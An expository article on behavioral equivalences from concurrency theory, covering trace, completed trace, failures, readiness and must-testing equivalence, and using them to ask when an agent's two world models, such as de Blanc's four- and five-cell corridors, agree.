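# Behavioral equivalences from traces to bisimulation, and when two world models agree

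## Processes, branching and the question of agreement

A behavioral equivalence is a rule for deciding when two systems behave the same way. Most such rules come from concurrency theory, the branch of computer science that studies systems able to do several things at once. Researchers in that field use them to check programs, counting a program as correct if it is equivalent to its specification under the chosen rule. There are many of these rules, and two systems can be equivalent under one but not another. One rule treats two systems as equivalent if they can go through the same sequences of events. A stricter one also compares what each system could have done instead at every point along the way.

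The same question arises when an agent that plans with a world model, meaning a representation of its environment as states, actions and observations, replaces that model with a better one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives a toy case in which an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells and then learns that the corridor has five. Comparing the two lists of states doesn't show whether the models agree, because the lists differ in length and come with no correspondence between old cells and new ones. The agent can instead compare the models' behavior, meaning which observations each model allows after which actions. Whether the models agree then depends on how much of that behavior counts, and so does what happens to any goal stated in terms of the old cells. De Blanc calls the predicament of an agent with such a goal an ontological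 crisis.

### Transition systems

A labelled transition system is the usual way to describe behavior. It consists of a set of states connected by arrows, each labelled with an action. Formally, it is a pair (P, →), where P is the set of states and → is a set of triples (p, a, q), with p and q in P and a in a fixed set of actions. Such a triple is written p –a→ q. In *The Linear Time*, which gives the standard classification of behavioral equivalences, Rob van Glabbeek interprets this to mean that p can start performing a and that, when a is complete, the system is in a state where q is its remaining behavior. A process is the behavior of a system from a given state onward, so each state has a corresponding process and the two words are nearly interchangeable. The system may be a machine, a protocol, a chess player or a row of falling dominoes.

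An action is any activity we choose to treat as a single unit. Making coffee can be one action or twenty, depending on the level of description. The arrow p –a→ q means only that a can happen at p in some surroundings. It does not specify how likely a is, how long it takes, or what decides between this arrow and the others leaving p.

We write p –σ→ q if a chain of arrows labelled with the sequence of actions σ leads from p to q. The sequence σ is a trace of p if it leads from p to some state, so the empty sequence ε is a trace of every process. The menu I(p) is the set of actions that p can perform next. A process is deterministic if each of its traces leads to exactly one state. In a nondeterministic process, the same sequence of actions can lead to different states, and someone who has seen only the sequence cannot tell which state was reached.

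A process is image-finite if each trace leads to only finitely many states. This condition is weaker than finite branching, which requires every reachable state to have only finitely many outgoing arrows. For example, a keypad that accepts any whole number as a single action, with one resulting state per number, is image-finite even though infinitely many arrows leave its first state. Several theorems that connect one equivalence with another hold for image-finite processes but fail without that condition.

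Process theorists write small processes as terms because drawing graphs is tedious. The term 0 is the process that does nothing. The term ap performs a and then behaves as p, which gives the arrow ap –a→ p. The term p+q has all the arrows of both p and q, and its first step determines whether it continues as p or q. Theorists drop the final 0 and let the prefix bind more tightly than the plus, so ab+ac means a(b0) + a(c0).

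### Two pairs of processes

In school arithmetic a(b+c) equals ab+ac, but as processes the two terms have different graphs. From a(b+c), one a-arrow leads to b+c, where the menu is {b, c}. From ab+ac, one a-arrow leads to a state whose menu is {b} and another to a state whose menu is {c}. Both processes have exactly the traces ε, a, ab and ac, but only the first still has a choice between b and c after a. These two processes are pair A.

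Lecturers often present pair A as two vending machines. In *Formale Spezifikation und Verifikation*, Tribastone compares a machine that takes a coin and then offers coffee or tea with one that takes a coin and then offers either only coffee or only tea. A user who wants coffee always gets it from the first machine, but may insert a coin into the second and find only tea on offer. The lecture's machines return to their first state after each drink, whereas pair A stops after one. Noll and Thiemann (2025) use the same machines in *Concurrency Theory* as an example of a pair that bisimulation, one of the strictest equivalences, tells apart.

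The difference is harder to observe in pair B, which consists of a(bc+bd) and abc+abd. Let a be sending in a job application, b the interview, c an offer and d a rejection. In a(bc+bd), the application leads to a single state with two outgoing b-arrows, one toward the offer and one toward the rejection, so the outcome is decided during the interview. In abc+abd, the outcome is decided when the application is sent, and the interview can't change it. Under either procedure, the applicant sees an application, an interview and then an answer.

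| Process | State after a | Menu there | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| a(b+c) | b+c | {b, c} | ε, a, ab, ac |
| ab+ac | b or c | {b} or {c} | ε, a, ab, ac |
| a(bc+bd) | bc+bd | {b} | ε, a, ab, abc, abd |
| abc+abd | bc or bd | {b} in both | ε, a, ab, abc, abd |

The menu column distinguishes the two processes in pair A but not the two in pair B. Checking later menus in pair B does not help, because after b each process is in a state with menu {c} or a state with menu {d}. Both processes in pair B are nondeterministic, but they branch at different depths. A third procedure, ab(c+d), would keep offer and rejection both open after the interview. It belongs to neither pair, and its menu of {c, d} after b distinguishes it from both processes in pair B.

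### World models as transition systems

We can derive a labelled transition system from what de Blanc calls a finite state model. At each time step, the agent emits a motor symbol, the model enters a hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol that depends on that state. Each motor symbol x has a matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a further matrix gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The transition system has an arrow from s to t labelled (x, o) whenever x takes s to t with positive probability and t emits o with positive probability. Each label therefore contains both the agent's action and the observation that follows.

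In the corridor, the agent moves left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end (r) or between them (m). From the leftmost of four cells, moving right (R) three times gives the trace (R, m)(R, m)(R, r). With five cells, the third step gives (R, m) instead. The two corridors therefore disagree under any rule that takes traces into account, and an agent that starts at the left end needs three steps to find out which one it is in.

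The two middle cells of the four-cell corridor look alike, so an agent that wakes up in one of them cannot tell which it is in, and its starting point is a set of states. Van Glabbeek handles such cases either by giving a set of states every observation that any of its members has, or by adding a new first state with an arrow to each possible starting state, with all the arrows carrying the same fresh label. Both methods give the same results for the equivalences he treats. In a world model, nondeterminism means that one history of actions and observations is compatible with several hidden states.

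The encoding discards the probabilities and keeps only the distinction between possible and impossible. It also combines a part that the agent controls with a part that it does not, which changes how pair A looks. In de Blanc's models every action is available in every state, since the probabilities of its results must add up to one. If the vending machine's coffee button is such an action, then pressing it when only tea is left must produce some observation, such as "nothing happens", so the refusal becomes an event. The sequence "coin, then coffee button with no result" is a trace of the second machine but not of the first, so in this form the two machines already differ in their traces.

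Pair A keeps its original form when b and c are different observations after the same action. Suppose a is tossing a coin under a cup, b is lifting the cup to find heads, and c is lifting it to find tails. After a, the coin is still spinning in a(b+c) but has already landed in ab+ac. The traces are the same, and the agent has no action that would test the difference. Pair B is of this kind from the start, because the offer and the rejection are two possible contents of one letter. So for world models, the distinctions that traces miss concern when the environment settles an outcome and what could still happen before it does.

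### The general recipe

Van Glabbeek's classification rests on a single construction. He imagines the process inside a black box and asks what an observer could do to the box and see. In the plainest version the box has a display with the name of the current action. Richer versions add switches that block actions, lamps that show the menu when the process is idle, or a device that copies the process in mid-run. A description of this kind is a testing scenario. Each scenario O assigns to a process p the set O(p) of all observations that p makes possible, and it fixes an equivalence:

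p and q are equivalent under O exactly when O(p) = O(q).

In the simplest scenario, the observer sees only a trace, and both pairs are equivalent. If the observer can also see the menu of available actions when the process stops, pair A is no longer equivalent, because "a, then menu {b, c}" is a possible observation of a(b+c) but not of ab+ac. Pair B remains equivalent even if the observer records every menu along the way. Copying the process distinguishes pair B, because two copies of a(bc+bd) made after a can end differently, one with c and the other with d. Two copies of abc+abd made after a always end with the same action, since by then the process is either bc or bd.

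Each set contains every observation the process could produce in any of its possible runs, but an experimenter sees only the runs that happen. One run that shows something outside O(q) proves that the box does not hold q, but no finite number of runs proves by itself that the box holds a process equivalent to q, because a run not yet seen might reveal a difference. An agent comparing two models has an advantage over an experimenter with two boxes, because it has both transition systems and can compute the sets, at least when they are small enough.

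The recipe also gives a one-sided comparison. If O(p) ⊆ O(q), then q permits every observation that p permits under scenario O. *Comparative concurrency semantics and refinement of actions* (van Glabbeek, 1996) describes the use of such orderings in system design, where an implementation settles choices that the specification left open and so cannot be equivalent to it. Learning often has the same form. An agent that discovers that some event never happens moves to a model with fewer possible observations, so the new model should not be required to be equivalent to the old one.

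An equivalence O is at least as coarse as another, N, if O identifies every pair of processes that N identifies. If O also identifies some pair that N separates, O is coarser and N is finer. A standard way to prove that O is at least as coarse as N is to give one method that computes O(p) from N(p) for every process p, since processes with equal N-sets then have equal O-sets. For instance, deleting the menus from a process's traces-with-final-menus gives its traces, so adding the lamps produces an equivalence at least as fine as trace equivalence. It is strictly finer because it separates pair A, which trace equivalence identifies. Two equivalences can also be incomparable, with each separating some pair that the other identifies. If finer equivalences are ranked higher, any collection of equivalences has a least upper bound, which identifies two processes exactly when every member of the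 collection does.

The finest equivalence is not necessarily the best one, because a fine rule can reject a new model over a difference that doesn't affect anything the agent cares about. Van Glabbeek holds that the theory should work out which equivalence suits which application, given the system's environment and its user's interests, rather than try to find the "true" one.

### Three other dimensions

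Van Glabbeek identifies four ways in which equivalences differ, one of which is whether they take account of when a choice is made. He sets the other three aside by restricting the class of processes he considers, and he does not cover probabilities or timing.

One of them is causal order. Two processes may allow the same orders of a and b, even though b depends on a in one process and the two are independent in the other. In an example from Van Glabbeek, jobs a and b run on separate processors, but if one processor finishes a before the other has started b, it may take on b as well. In a rival design, an early decision fixes whether b runs separately or queues behind a on the same processor. Under many equivalences in the literature, the second design counts as a correct version of the first. But if a is split into two steps, a1 and a2, and a2 needs the result of b, the rival design can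 deadlock, with b queuing behind a2 and a2 waiting for b. The original design never does. Two designs can therefore be equivalent when a is treated as a single action and differ when it is split into steps. This problem does not arise in the classification because it covers only sequential processes, which perform at most one action at a time.

Equivalences also differ in how they treat silent steps, internal moves that the observer cannot see and that process theorists write as τ. This matters when one model describes in ten steps what another describes in one. The basic classification covers only processes without silent steps.

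The last is infinite behavior. Take a process whose first a-step leads into one of infinitely many branches, one for each finite length, so that it can perform a any finite number of times and must then stop. Adding a branch on which a goes on forever leaves the finite traces unchanged but gives the process an infinite trace. This cannot happen with image-finite processes, because their finite traces determine their infinite ones, by an argument van Glabbeek gives. Suppose every finite beginning of an infinite sequence is a trace of an image-finite process p. The first action leads to finitely many states, so at least one of them must allow arbitrarily long continuations of the sequence. Moving to that state and repeating the argument gives an infinite path that follows the whole sequence. A world model with finitely many states is always image-finite.

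## Trace equivalence: only sequences of events count

Two processes p and q are trace equivalent exactly when T(p) = T(q), where T(p) is the set of traces of p. The observer in this scenario watches a display on the black box and writes down the action names in order. Van Glabbeek specifies that the name of the last action stays on the display when the process stops, so an observer who keeps seeing the same name can't tell whether the process has stopped or the action is taking a long time.

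We can also describe traces with a small language of formulas. It contains ⊤, which holds of every process, and aφ, which holds of p if some a-step from p leads to a state where φ holds. So ab⊤ holds of p exactly when ab is a trace of p, and two processes are trace equivalent exactly when they satisfy the same formulas. The language has no "and" or "not". With "and" we could write a(b⊤ ∧ c⊤), which holds if some a-step leads to a state where both b and c are possible. This formula holds of a(b+c) but not of ab+ac. No formula in the original language separates these two processes (pair A), because they have the same traces.

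Hoare (1981), in *A Model for Communicating Sequential Processes*, defines a process as a set of traces that contains the empty trace and every prefix of each trace in the set. A choice between P and Q is the union P ∪ Q. If P and Q must perform every event together, their combination is the intersection P ∩ Q.

Hoare's example is a machine that sells biscuits. A 10p coin buys a large or a small packet. After a 5p coin, the customer can only take a small packet or insert another 5p. One customer puts in a coin without looking at it and then tries to take a large packet. The traces that the machine and this customer share are ε, "10p", "10p, large" and "5p". These traces are enough to show that the two get stuck after 5p, because none of them continues past that coin.

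A trace set therefore shows that a process stops after a given trace only if it stops there on every run with that trace. Hoare's process ABORT, which never does anything, has the trace set {ε}, so P ∪ ABORT = P for every P. A choice between a working machine and a broken one is then the same process as the working machine. This is harmless where Hoare uses it, because the environment makes the choice, and a customer who wants biscuits will choose the machine that sells them. He says that the model is not meant for certain problems of nondeterminism, and he avoids them by restricting the processes he considers. Treating the two as the same process does matter if something inside the machine, rather than the customer, makes the choice.

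### Noticing that the process has stopped

The standard example compares ab+a with ab, where a is a cash machine taking in a card and b is the machine paying out. The machine ab always pays out, while ab+a sometimes pays out and sometimes stops with the card inside. Both have the trace set {ε, a, ab}, so they are trace equivalent.

To separate them, van Glabbeek changes the display so that it goes blank when the process can do nothing more. A sequence σ is a completed trace of p if p –σ→ q for some state q whose menu I(q) is empty. CT(p) is the set of completed traces of p, and two processes are completed trace equivalent when they have the same T and the same CT. CT(ab) is {ab}, while CT(ab+a) is {a, ab}. The matching language adds a formula 0 to the trace language. This formula holds of a process with an empty menu, so a0 holds of ab+a but not of ab.

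The definition includes T as well as CT because a process that never stops has no completed traces. A clock that ticks forever and a bell that rings forever both have an empty CT, and only their ordinary traces differ. For a finite process, one with finitely many paths through its graph, CT is enough, since every trace is the beginning of some completed one.

Both equivalences are called "linear time" because they treat behavior as a collection of separate runs, each a single line of events. *Linear Time and Branching Time Semantics for Recursion with Merge* (de Bakker, Bergstra and colleagues, 1984) describes linear time as "nothing but trace theory" and gives both members of pair A the same set, {ab, ac}. Its sets contain only complete runs, so ab+a gets {a, ab} and ab gets {ab}. Its version of linear time therefore distinguishes the two cash machines, as completed trace equivalence does.

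Van Glabbeek gives a reason to distinguish ab from ab+a even when an observer can't detect a stop. He argues that if we can only watch which actions occur, there seems to be no reason to distinguish processes with the same traces, and one might extend this to ab and ab+a. But a buyer of ab can get a guarantee that b will happen on every run, provided a comes to an end, and no seller can honestly give that guarantee for ab+a. The guarantee is about all runs at once, so it can differ between two processes even if no single observation does.

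He makes this precise for finite processes by defining a test as a set t of sequences. A process p must pass t if CT(p) ⊆ t. For example, t could be the set of all sequences that contain b, or the set of those in which b comes directly after every a. The process ab must pass the first test, but ab+a need not, because ab+a has a as a completed trace. Suppose q must pass every test that p must pass. Since p must pass the test CT(p), so must q, and therefore CT(q) ⊆ CT(p). Conversely, if CT(q) ⊆ CT(p), then any t that contains CT(p) also contains CT(q). A finite process therefore gives every guarantee that another gives exactly when its completed traces are among the other's.

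Plain trace inclusion preserves guarantees that something never happens, but not guarantees that something will happen. If T(q) ⊆ T(p) and a forbidden event occurs in no trace of p, it occurs in no trace of q either. But the process 0 has only the trace ε, so its trace set is included in every other. If trace inclusion were all that "q correctly implements p" meant, a cash machine that never switches on would be a correct implementation.

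Completed traces don't distinguish the processes in pair A, because both a(b+c) and ab+ac always stop after ab or ac. Two processes can also be completed trace equivalent on their own but not when each is placed in the same larger system, a defect that failures equivalence repairs.

### The tree of a trace set

Every process is trace equivalent to a deterministic one. The proof builds the deterministic process directly out of the traces.

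The trace set T of a process p contains the empty trace ε and every prefix of each of its members. We can make T into a tree by taking its members as states, with ε as the start state, and drawing an arrow labelled a from σ to σa whenever both are in T. Each state is a history, and each arrow adds one action to it.

At most one path from the start spells out a given sequence σ, and it ends in the state σ. This holds for ε, where the path has no arrows. If it holds for σ, it holds for σa, because the only a-arrow out of σ goes to σa. So each trace leads to exactly one state, and the tree is deterministic. Its traces are exactly the members of T. If σ is in T, so are all its beginnings, so the path that spells out σ exists. Conversely, any path that spells out σ ends in the state σ, and every state is a member of T.

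By the same construction, any set that contains ε and every prefix of its members is the trace set of its own tree. Trace sets are therefore exactly the sets that satisfy Hoare's two conditions on a process.

| Process | Traces | Completed traces | Tree of its traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | ε, a, ab | ab | ab |
| ab+a | ε, a, ab | a, ab | ab |
| a(b+c) | ε, a, ab, ac | ab, ac | a(b+c) |
| ab+ac | ε, a, ab, ac | ab, ac | a(b+c) |
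| a(bc+bd) | ε, a, ab, abc, abd | abc, abd | ab(c+d) |
| abc+abd | ε, a, ab, abc, abd | abc, abd | ab(c+d) |

In each row, every choice in the tree comes only where the traces diverge. Both job-application procedures in pair B become ab(c+d), where the answer is still undecided after the interview.

If the original process can run forever, the tree is infinite, even when the process has only one state. In a more compact deterministic process, each state is the set of all original states that a particular trace can lead to. The a-arrow from a set S goes to the set of all states that an a-step can reach from a member of S, if there are any. Automata theorists call this the subset construction. If the original has n states, the compact version has at most 2ⁿ − 1, one for each non-empty set of original states, so it is finite but can be much larger than the original.

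For a world model, each of these sets contains the states that the agent's history leaves possible. In the four-cell corridor, an agent that wakes up in one of the two middle cells starts from the set {2, 3}. If it moves right and still sees a middle cell, the set becomes {3}. If it sees the right-hand end instead, the set becomes {4}. In a five-cell corridor, the agent would start from {2, 3, 4} and could move right twice and see a middle cell both times, which is impossible in the shorter corridor. Each set, which represents the agent's uncertainty about its position, is a single state of a deterministic model with the same traces as the original.

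Under trace equivalence, nondeterminism is a property of the graph used to represent a system, not of the system itself. A property of the system should hold of all equivalent processes or of none, and every nondeterministic process is trace equivalent to a deterministic one. Suppose that two models of a coin under a cup differ on whether the coin has already landed before anyone lifts the cup. If they allow the same sequences of observations, they are trace equivalent and differ only in notation.

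With completed traces, the conclusion holds only in part. In a deterministic process, a trace leads to one state, which either can continue or can't, so no completed trace is the beginning of a longer trace. Hence ab+a is not completed trace equivalent to any deterministic process, since the only candidate is ab, which never stops after a. But if none of a process's completed traces can be extended to a longer trace, its tree has the same completed traces as the process. So an observer who can notice a stop has evidence of nondeterminism only when the process sometimes stops after a sequence and sometimes continues after the same sequence. The processes in Pair A never do this, so ab+ac is still completed trace equivalent to the deterministic a(b+c).

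### Infinite runs

The traces so far are all finite. An infinite sequence a₁a₂a₃… is an infinite trace of p if p can perform a₁, a₂, a₃, … one after another without end. T∞(p) is the set of infinite traces of p, and p and q are infinitary trace equivalent when T(p) = T(q) and T∞(p) = T∞(q).

If a process has one branch of a-steps for each finite length, adding an endless branch of a-steps changes T∞ but not T or CT. Without the endless branch, the process must eventually stop, though there is no fixed limit on how many steps it can take first. An observer who can watch only for a finite time can't tell the two processes apart, but a buyer who wants a machine that halts has reason to prefer the one without the endless branch.

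For image-finite processes the difference disappears, because their finite traces determine their infinite ones. The argument is an instance of Kőnig's lemma, by which an infinite tree has an infinite path if each node has only finitely many children. Each step must lead to a state that still allows arbitrarily long continuations of the trace, since other arrows with the right label may lead to dead ends. For example, a process that can either repeat a forever or do a once and stop has an a-step to a state with no further steps. The argument fails for the process with a branch for every finite length and no endless one, because its first a-step can lead to infinitely many states, none of which allows arbitrarily long continuations.

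De Bakker and colleagues build the same conclusion into their model. They define the distance between two different sequences as 2^(1−n), where n is the first place at which they differ, so abc and abde are 1/4 apart. They allow only closed sets of runs, meaning sets that contain the limit of any sequence of their members that draw ever closer together. The set of all finite runs of a's is not closed because it lacks the infinite run, which longer and longer finite runs approach. So a process that can run for any finite time but not forever has no meaning in their model.

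Two processes are infinitary completed trace equivalent if they agree on CT and T∞. They then also agree on T, because every trace is a prefix of a completed or infinite trace. This equivalence is finer than both completed trace equivalence and infinitary trace equivalence. Neither of those is finer than the other, because ab+a and ab differ only in their completed traces, while the two processes with infinitely many branches differ only in an infinite trace.

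Counting infinite traces can invalidate a common proof method. Process theorists often show that two processes are equivalent by showing that both solve the same equation, which works only if the equation has a single solution up to equivalence. Van Glabbeek points out that under infinitary trace equivalence, both of the infinitely branching processes solve X = aX + a, because putting an a before either process and adding the option of doing a single a leaves its set of traces unchanged. The equation therefore has two inequivalent solutions. Under ordinary trace equivalence the two processes are equivalent, so they don't count as different solutions.

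### Counting only accepting runs

Automata theory has a related notion called language equivalence. An automaton is a transition system in which some states are marked as accepting, and its language L(p) is the set of sequences that lead from the start to an accepting state. Two automata are language equivalent when their languages are equal. Van Glabbeek classifies this relation as coarser than trace equivalence, which for automata means agreement on both T and L.

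Two door locks can have the same language but different traces. Suppose one accepts the code 47 and has no arrows for any other key, while the other also lets the user press 5 and then stays shut for good. Both have the language {47}, but only the second has the trace 5. Language equivalence ignores actions after which no accepting state can be reached. If every state can reach an accepting state, there are no such actions, and the language determines the traces, which are the prefixes of accepted sequences. If the accepting states are exactly those with no available actions, the language is the set of completed traces.

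If an agent's two world models agree only on which sequences of events end in success, they can still differ on whether a wrong step is impossible or can be taken but makes success unreachable.

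## Failures, readiness and testing equivalence: what a system can refuse

If a vending machine has only tea left when the coin goes in, it hasn't stopped, so an observer who waits for the display to go blank doesn't learn that coffee is missing. To find out, the observer has to block tea and see whether the machine can still go on. Van Glabbeek's failures machine allows this by adding a switch for each action to the display, which still goes blank when nothing is happening. The observer can turn actions on or off at any time, and the process can start only the actions that are on. If every action it could take next is off, the process halts. The observer then writes down the trace σ so far and the set X of actions that were on, all of which the process has just refused.

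### Failure pairs

A pair ⟨σ, X⟩ is a failure pair of p if p –σ→ q for some state q with I(q) ∩ X = ∅. X is a refusal set, and F(p) is the set of all failure pairs of p. Two processes p and q are failures equivalent when F(p) = F(q). Brookes, Hoare and Roscoe introduced this equivalence in *A Theory of Communicating Sequential Processes* (1984).

For pair A, suppose that a, b and c are the only actions. The table lists the sets that each process can refuse after each trace.

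| Trace | a(b+c) can refuse | ab+ac can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| ε | every subset of {b, c} | every subset of {b, c} |
| a | ∅, {a} | ∅, {a}, {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c} |
| ab | every subset of {a, b, c} | every subset of {a, b, c} |
| ac | every subset of {a, b, c} | every subset of {a, b, c} |

The process a(b+c) has 22 failure pairs and ab+ac has 26. The four extra pairs all have the trace a, after which ab+ac may be in a state where b is impossible or in one where c is impossible. Neither process can refuse {b, c} after a, because every state it could be in allows b or c.

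The failure pairs also determine the traces and the completed traces. A sequence σ is a trace exactly when ⟨σ, ∅⟩ is a failure pair, since every state refuses the empty set. It is a completed trace exactly when the process, after σ, can refuse the set of all actions. Failures equivalence is therefore at least as fine as completed trace equivalence, and pair A shows it is strictly finer.

Every failure pair of a(b+c) is also one of ab+ac. If we read inclusion as "correctly implements", a machine that always offers both drinks implements one that offers only coffee or only tea, but not the other way round. Failure inclusion also rules out the cash machine that never switches on, which counts as an implementation of anything under trace inclusion. That machine, 0, can refuse a card at the start and ab can't, so F(0) is not included in F(ab).

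Hoare's two conditions determine which sets of sequences are trace sets. Van Glabbeek gives four conditions that do the same for failure sets, if a process may have several starting states:

- ⟨ε, ∅⟩ is in the set.
- If ⟨σ, ∅⟩ is in the set, so is ⟨ρ, ∅⟩ for every beginning ρ of σ.
- If ⟨σ, X⟩ is in the set, so is ⟨σ, Y⟩ for every Y ⊆ X.
- If ⟨σ, X⟩ is in the set and no action in Y can ever follow σ, then ⟨σ, X ∪ Y⟩ is in the set.

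Because of the last condition, we only have to record refusals of actions that sometimes follow σ. The interesting refusals after a in pair A are therefore just {b} and {c}.

Brookes and his co-authors allowed only finite refusal sets, arguing that a realistic environment can offer only finitely many events at a time. This restriction matters when a process branches infinitely. Suppose a machine responds to the action a by picking a whole number n, and then accepts only the code n. A faulty copy does the same but sometimes jams after a. If the observer offers any finite set of codes, the sound machine may refuse them all, because it may have picked a number outside the set. The observer can tell the two machines apart only by offering every code at once. The finite and unrestricted versions of the equivalence agree whenever at least one of the two processes is finitely branching.

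### Menus, and refusals along the way

One way to give the observer more information is to add a lamp for each action, which lights up when the process has halted and could perform that action if it were allowed. The observer then sees the whole menu of possible actions, whereas a failure pair shows only that the menu contains nothing from X. A ready pair of p is a pair ⟨σ, X⟩ such that p –σ→ q for some q with I(q) = X. Two processes are ready equivalent if they have the same ready pairs. Ready pairs determine failure pairs, because p can refuse X after σ exactly when it has a ready pair ⟨σ, Y⟩ with X ∩ Y = ∅.

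Readiness equivalence distinguishes some processes that failures equivalence treats as equal. For example, ab+ac describes a vending machine that takes a coin (a) and then offers either only coffee (b) or only tea (c), while ab+ac+a(b+c) describes one that sometimes offers both. After the coin, the extra state b+c can refuse only ∅ and {a}, which the other two states can also refuse. The third branch therefore adds no failure pairs, but it does add the ready pair ⟨a, {b, c}⟩.

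Failure trace semantics lets the process continue after a refusal. In the failures machine, the observation ends when the process halts, but in the failure trace machine, the process waits until the observer turns on an action it can perform. The observer records a failure trace, which is a sequence of actions and refusal sets. For example, a{b}ce means that the process did a, refused b, and then did c and e. Formally, a process p can refuse a set of actions X if I(p) ∩ X = ∅, where I(p) is the set of actions p can perform next, and refusing X leaves p in the same state. Two processes are failure trace equivalent if they have the same set of failure traces.

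To see why this gives more information, imagine that a user logs in (a) and lands on one of two servers. One server can print (b) and the other can scan (f), and both can run a search (c). On the printing server the search uses the old catalogue (d), and on the scanning server it uses the new one (e). In a rival system, the catalogues are the other way round. The two systems are

a(b+cd) + a(f+ce) and a(b+ce) + a(f+cd).

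Both systems have the menus {b, c} and {c, f} after a, and the menus {d} and {e} after ac, so their ready pairs are the same. But if a user logs in, fails to print and then searches, the first system uses the new catalogue and the second uses the old one, so the failure trace a{b}ce belongs only to the first. Readiness doesn't distinguish the systems because each ready pair contains only one menu from a run, either the one after login or the one after the search.

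Combining the lamps with the ability to continue gives ready trace equivalence. A ready trace is a sequence of actions and menus, and two processes are equivalent if they have the same ready traces. Recording the menu at every step gives the same equivalence as recording it only when the observer chooses, because leaving out menus adds no information. The four equivalences form a square.

| What the observer learns | Once, at the end of the run | Throughout the run |
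|---|---|---|
| That the process refused an offer | failures | failure traces |
| The exact menu | readiness | ready traces |

Moving right or down in the square gives a finer equivalence. Readiness and failure traces are incomparable, since each distinguishes two processes that the other treats as equivalent.

| Pair of processes | Failures | Readiness | Failure traces | Ready traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
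| a(b+c) and ab+ac | differ | differ | differ | differ |
| ab+ac and ab+ac+a(b+c) | same | differ | same | differ |
| the two login systems | same | same | differ | differ |
| a(bc+bd) and abc+abd | same | same | same | same |

For the second row, the two processes must have the same failure traces, and van Glabbeek gives a way to check this without listing them all. For every path in one graph, we look for a path in the other with the same actions and with a menu at each state that is contained in the corresponding menu of the original. Such a path allows at least the same refusals. If every path in each graph has such a match in the other, the processes are failure trace equivalent. The path through b+c that ends with b has the menus {a}, {b, c} and ∅, and the path through the coffee-only state covers it with {a}, {b} and ∅. The path through the tea-only state covers the path that ends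 with c in the same way.

The last row is pair B. To separate those processes, the observer must do something else, such as copy the process in mid-run.

### May and must testing

In the machines so far, the observer stands outside the process, but we can also treat the observer as a second process. The 2019 retrospective *Thirty-five years of "Testing Equivalences for Processes"* traces the idea behind testing equivalence to Leibniz, who held that two mathematical objects are equal if no test distinguishes them. *Testing Equivalences for Processes* (De Nicola and Hennessy, 1984) applied this idea to concurrent systems.

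In their setting, a test is a process in which some states count as success. It runs in step with the process being tested, so an action happens only if both can perform it, although the test may also take silent steps. A run continues until no further step is possible, or forever. A process p may pass a test if at least one run reaches success, and it must pass the test if every run does. Two processes are may-equivalent if they may pass the same tests, and must-equivalent if they must pass the same tests. De Nicola and Hennessy's third equivalence requires both.

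For example, suppose a test does a, then b, and then succeeds. Its only run with a(b+c) succeeds. With ab+ac, the a-step may lead to the state where only c is possible, and the run then ends without success because the test can do only b. So a(b+c) must pass the test, while ab+ac may pass it but need not.

May-equivalence is the same as trace equivalence. For any sequence σ, a tester that performs σ and then succeeds shows whether σ is a trace. Conversely, every successful run follows some trace of the process, so any other process with that trace can pass the same test. Must-equivalence is the same as failures equivalence for finitely branching processes without silent steps. *Process Behaviour* (2010) connects may testing with trace theory and must testing with failures-based models.

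Van Glabbeek credits the second result to De Nicola, who used statements of the form "p after σ MUST X". Such a statement means that every state p can reach by σ has some action from X in its menu, which is true exactly when ⟨σ, X⟩ is not a failure pair of p. De Nicola also showed that two equivalences Kennaway and Darondeau had proposed separately are the same as failures equivalence on this class of processes.

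Must testing reveals the failure pairs of a process p. For any trace σ and finite set X, there is a tester that performs σ, then offers the actions in X, and succeeds after any of them. At each point before it has finished σ, the tester can also take a silent step to success, so a run in which p can't complete σ still succeeds. A run can fail only if p completes σ and then refuses X. Hence p must pass this test exactly when ⟨σ, X⟩ is not in F(p). Finite sets X are enough because the processes are finitely branching.

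Conversely, the failure pairs determine the results of all must tests. Suppose that F(p) = F(q) and that p has an unsuccessful run with some tester. Then q has one too. If p's run is finite, it ends after some trace σ with the tester offering a set X that p refuses. Since q can also reach a state after σ that refuses X, the tester can follow the same path with q. If p performs infinitely many actions, q can follow the same infinite trace, because finitely branching processes with the same finite traces have the same infinite ones. Otherwise, p stops after a finite trace while the tester takes silent steps forever, and q can perform that trace too.

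Silent steps in the process itself would complicate the argument, because the process could diverge, meaning it runs internally forever, and never respond to the tester. *Fair Testing* therefore describes must testing in general as a combination of failures and divergence.

We can decide failures equivalence for two finite models with the subset construction. We label each set of states with the menus of its members, then delete any menu that contains a smaller one in the same label. The models are failures equivalent exactly when they have the same traces and each trace leads to the same label in both. After the trace a, the label for a(b+c) has one menu, {b, c}, and the label for ab+ac has two, {b} and {c}. The process ab+ac+a(b+c) has the same label as ab+ac, because its third menu, {b, c}, contains {b} and is deleted. If we keep all the menus, the same method decides readiness equivalence.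 In *Testing Equivalence as a Bisimulation Equivalence*, Cleaveland and Hennessy transform transition systems in a related way so that bisimulation algorithms can decide testing equivalence.

### Running in step, and full abstraction

An equivalence is compositional for an operation if applying the operation to equivalent processes always gives equivalent results. Without this property, replacing a part of a system with an equivalent part may change how the whole behaves.

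Take the operation that runs two processes in step, written p ∩ q. Its states are pairs (s, t), and it has an arrow labelled a from (s, t) to (s′, t′) whenever s –a→ s′ and t –a→ t′. Trace equivalence is compositional for this operation because T(p ∩ q) = T(p) ∩ T(q). Completed trace equivalence isn't, and pair A shows why. Both members of the pair have the completed traces ab and ac. If we run each of them in step with ab, the results are

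- a(b+c) ∩ ab, which always performs ab and has the single completed trace ab;
- (ab+ac) ∩ ab, which can get stuck after a and has the completed traces a and ab.

Two processes that never deadlock early on their own can therefore differ in whether they deadlock with a partner. To tell such processes apart, we need an equivalence that is compositional for ∩ and at least as fine as completed trace equivalence. Many equivalences meet these two requirements. The coarsest of them makes only the distinctions that the requirements force, and it is called fully abstract for those requirements. Van Glabbeek proves that this coarsest equivalence is failures equivalence.

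The proof first shows that failures equivalence meets both requirements. We have already seen that F(p) determines the completed traces of p. For compositionality, consider a state (s, t) of p ∩ q. It can perform the actions that both s and t can perform, so it refuses a set X exactly when each action in X is impossible in s or t. Hence ⟨σ, X⟩ is in F(p ∩ q) exactly when X = Y ∪ Z for some ⟨σ, Y⟩ in F(p) and ⟨σ, Z⟩ in F(q). So F(p) and F(q) determine F(p ∩ q), and replacing p or q with a failures equivalent process doesn't change F(p ∩ q).

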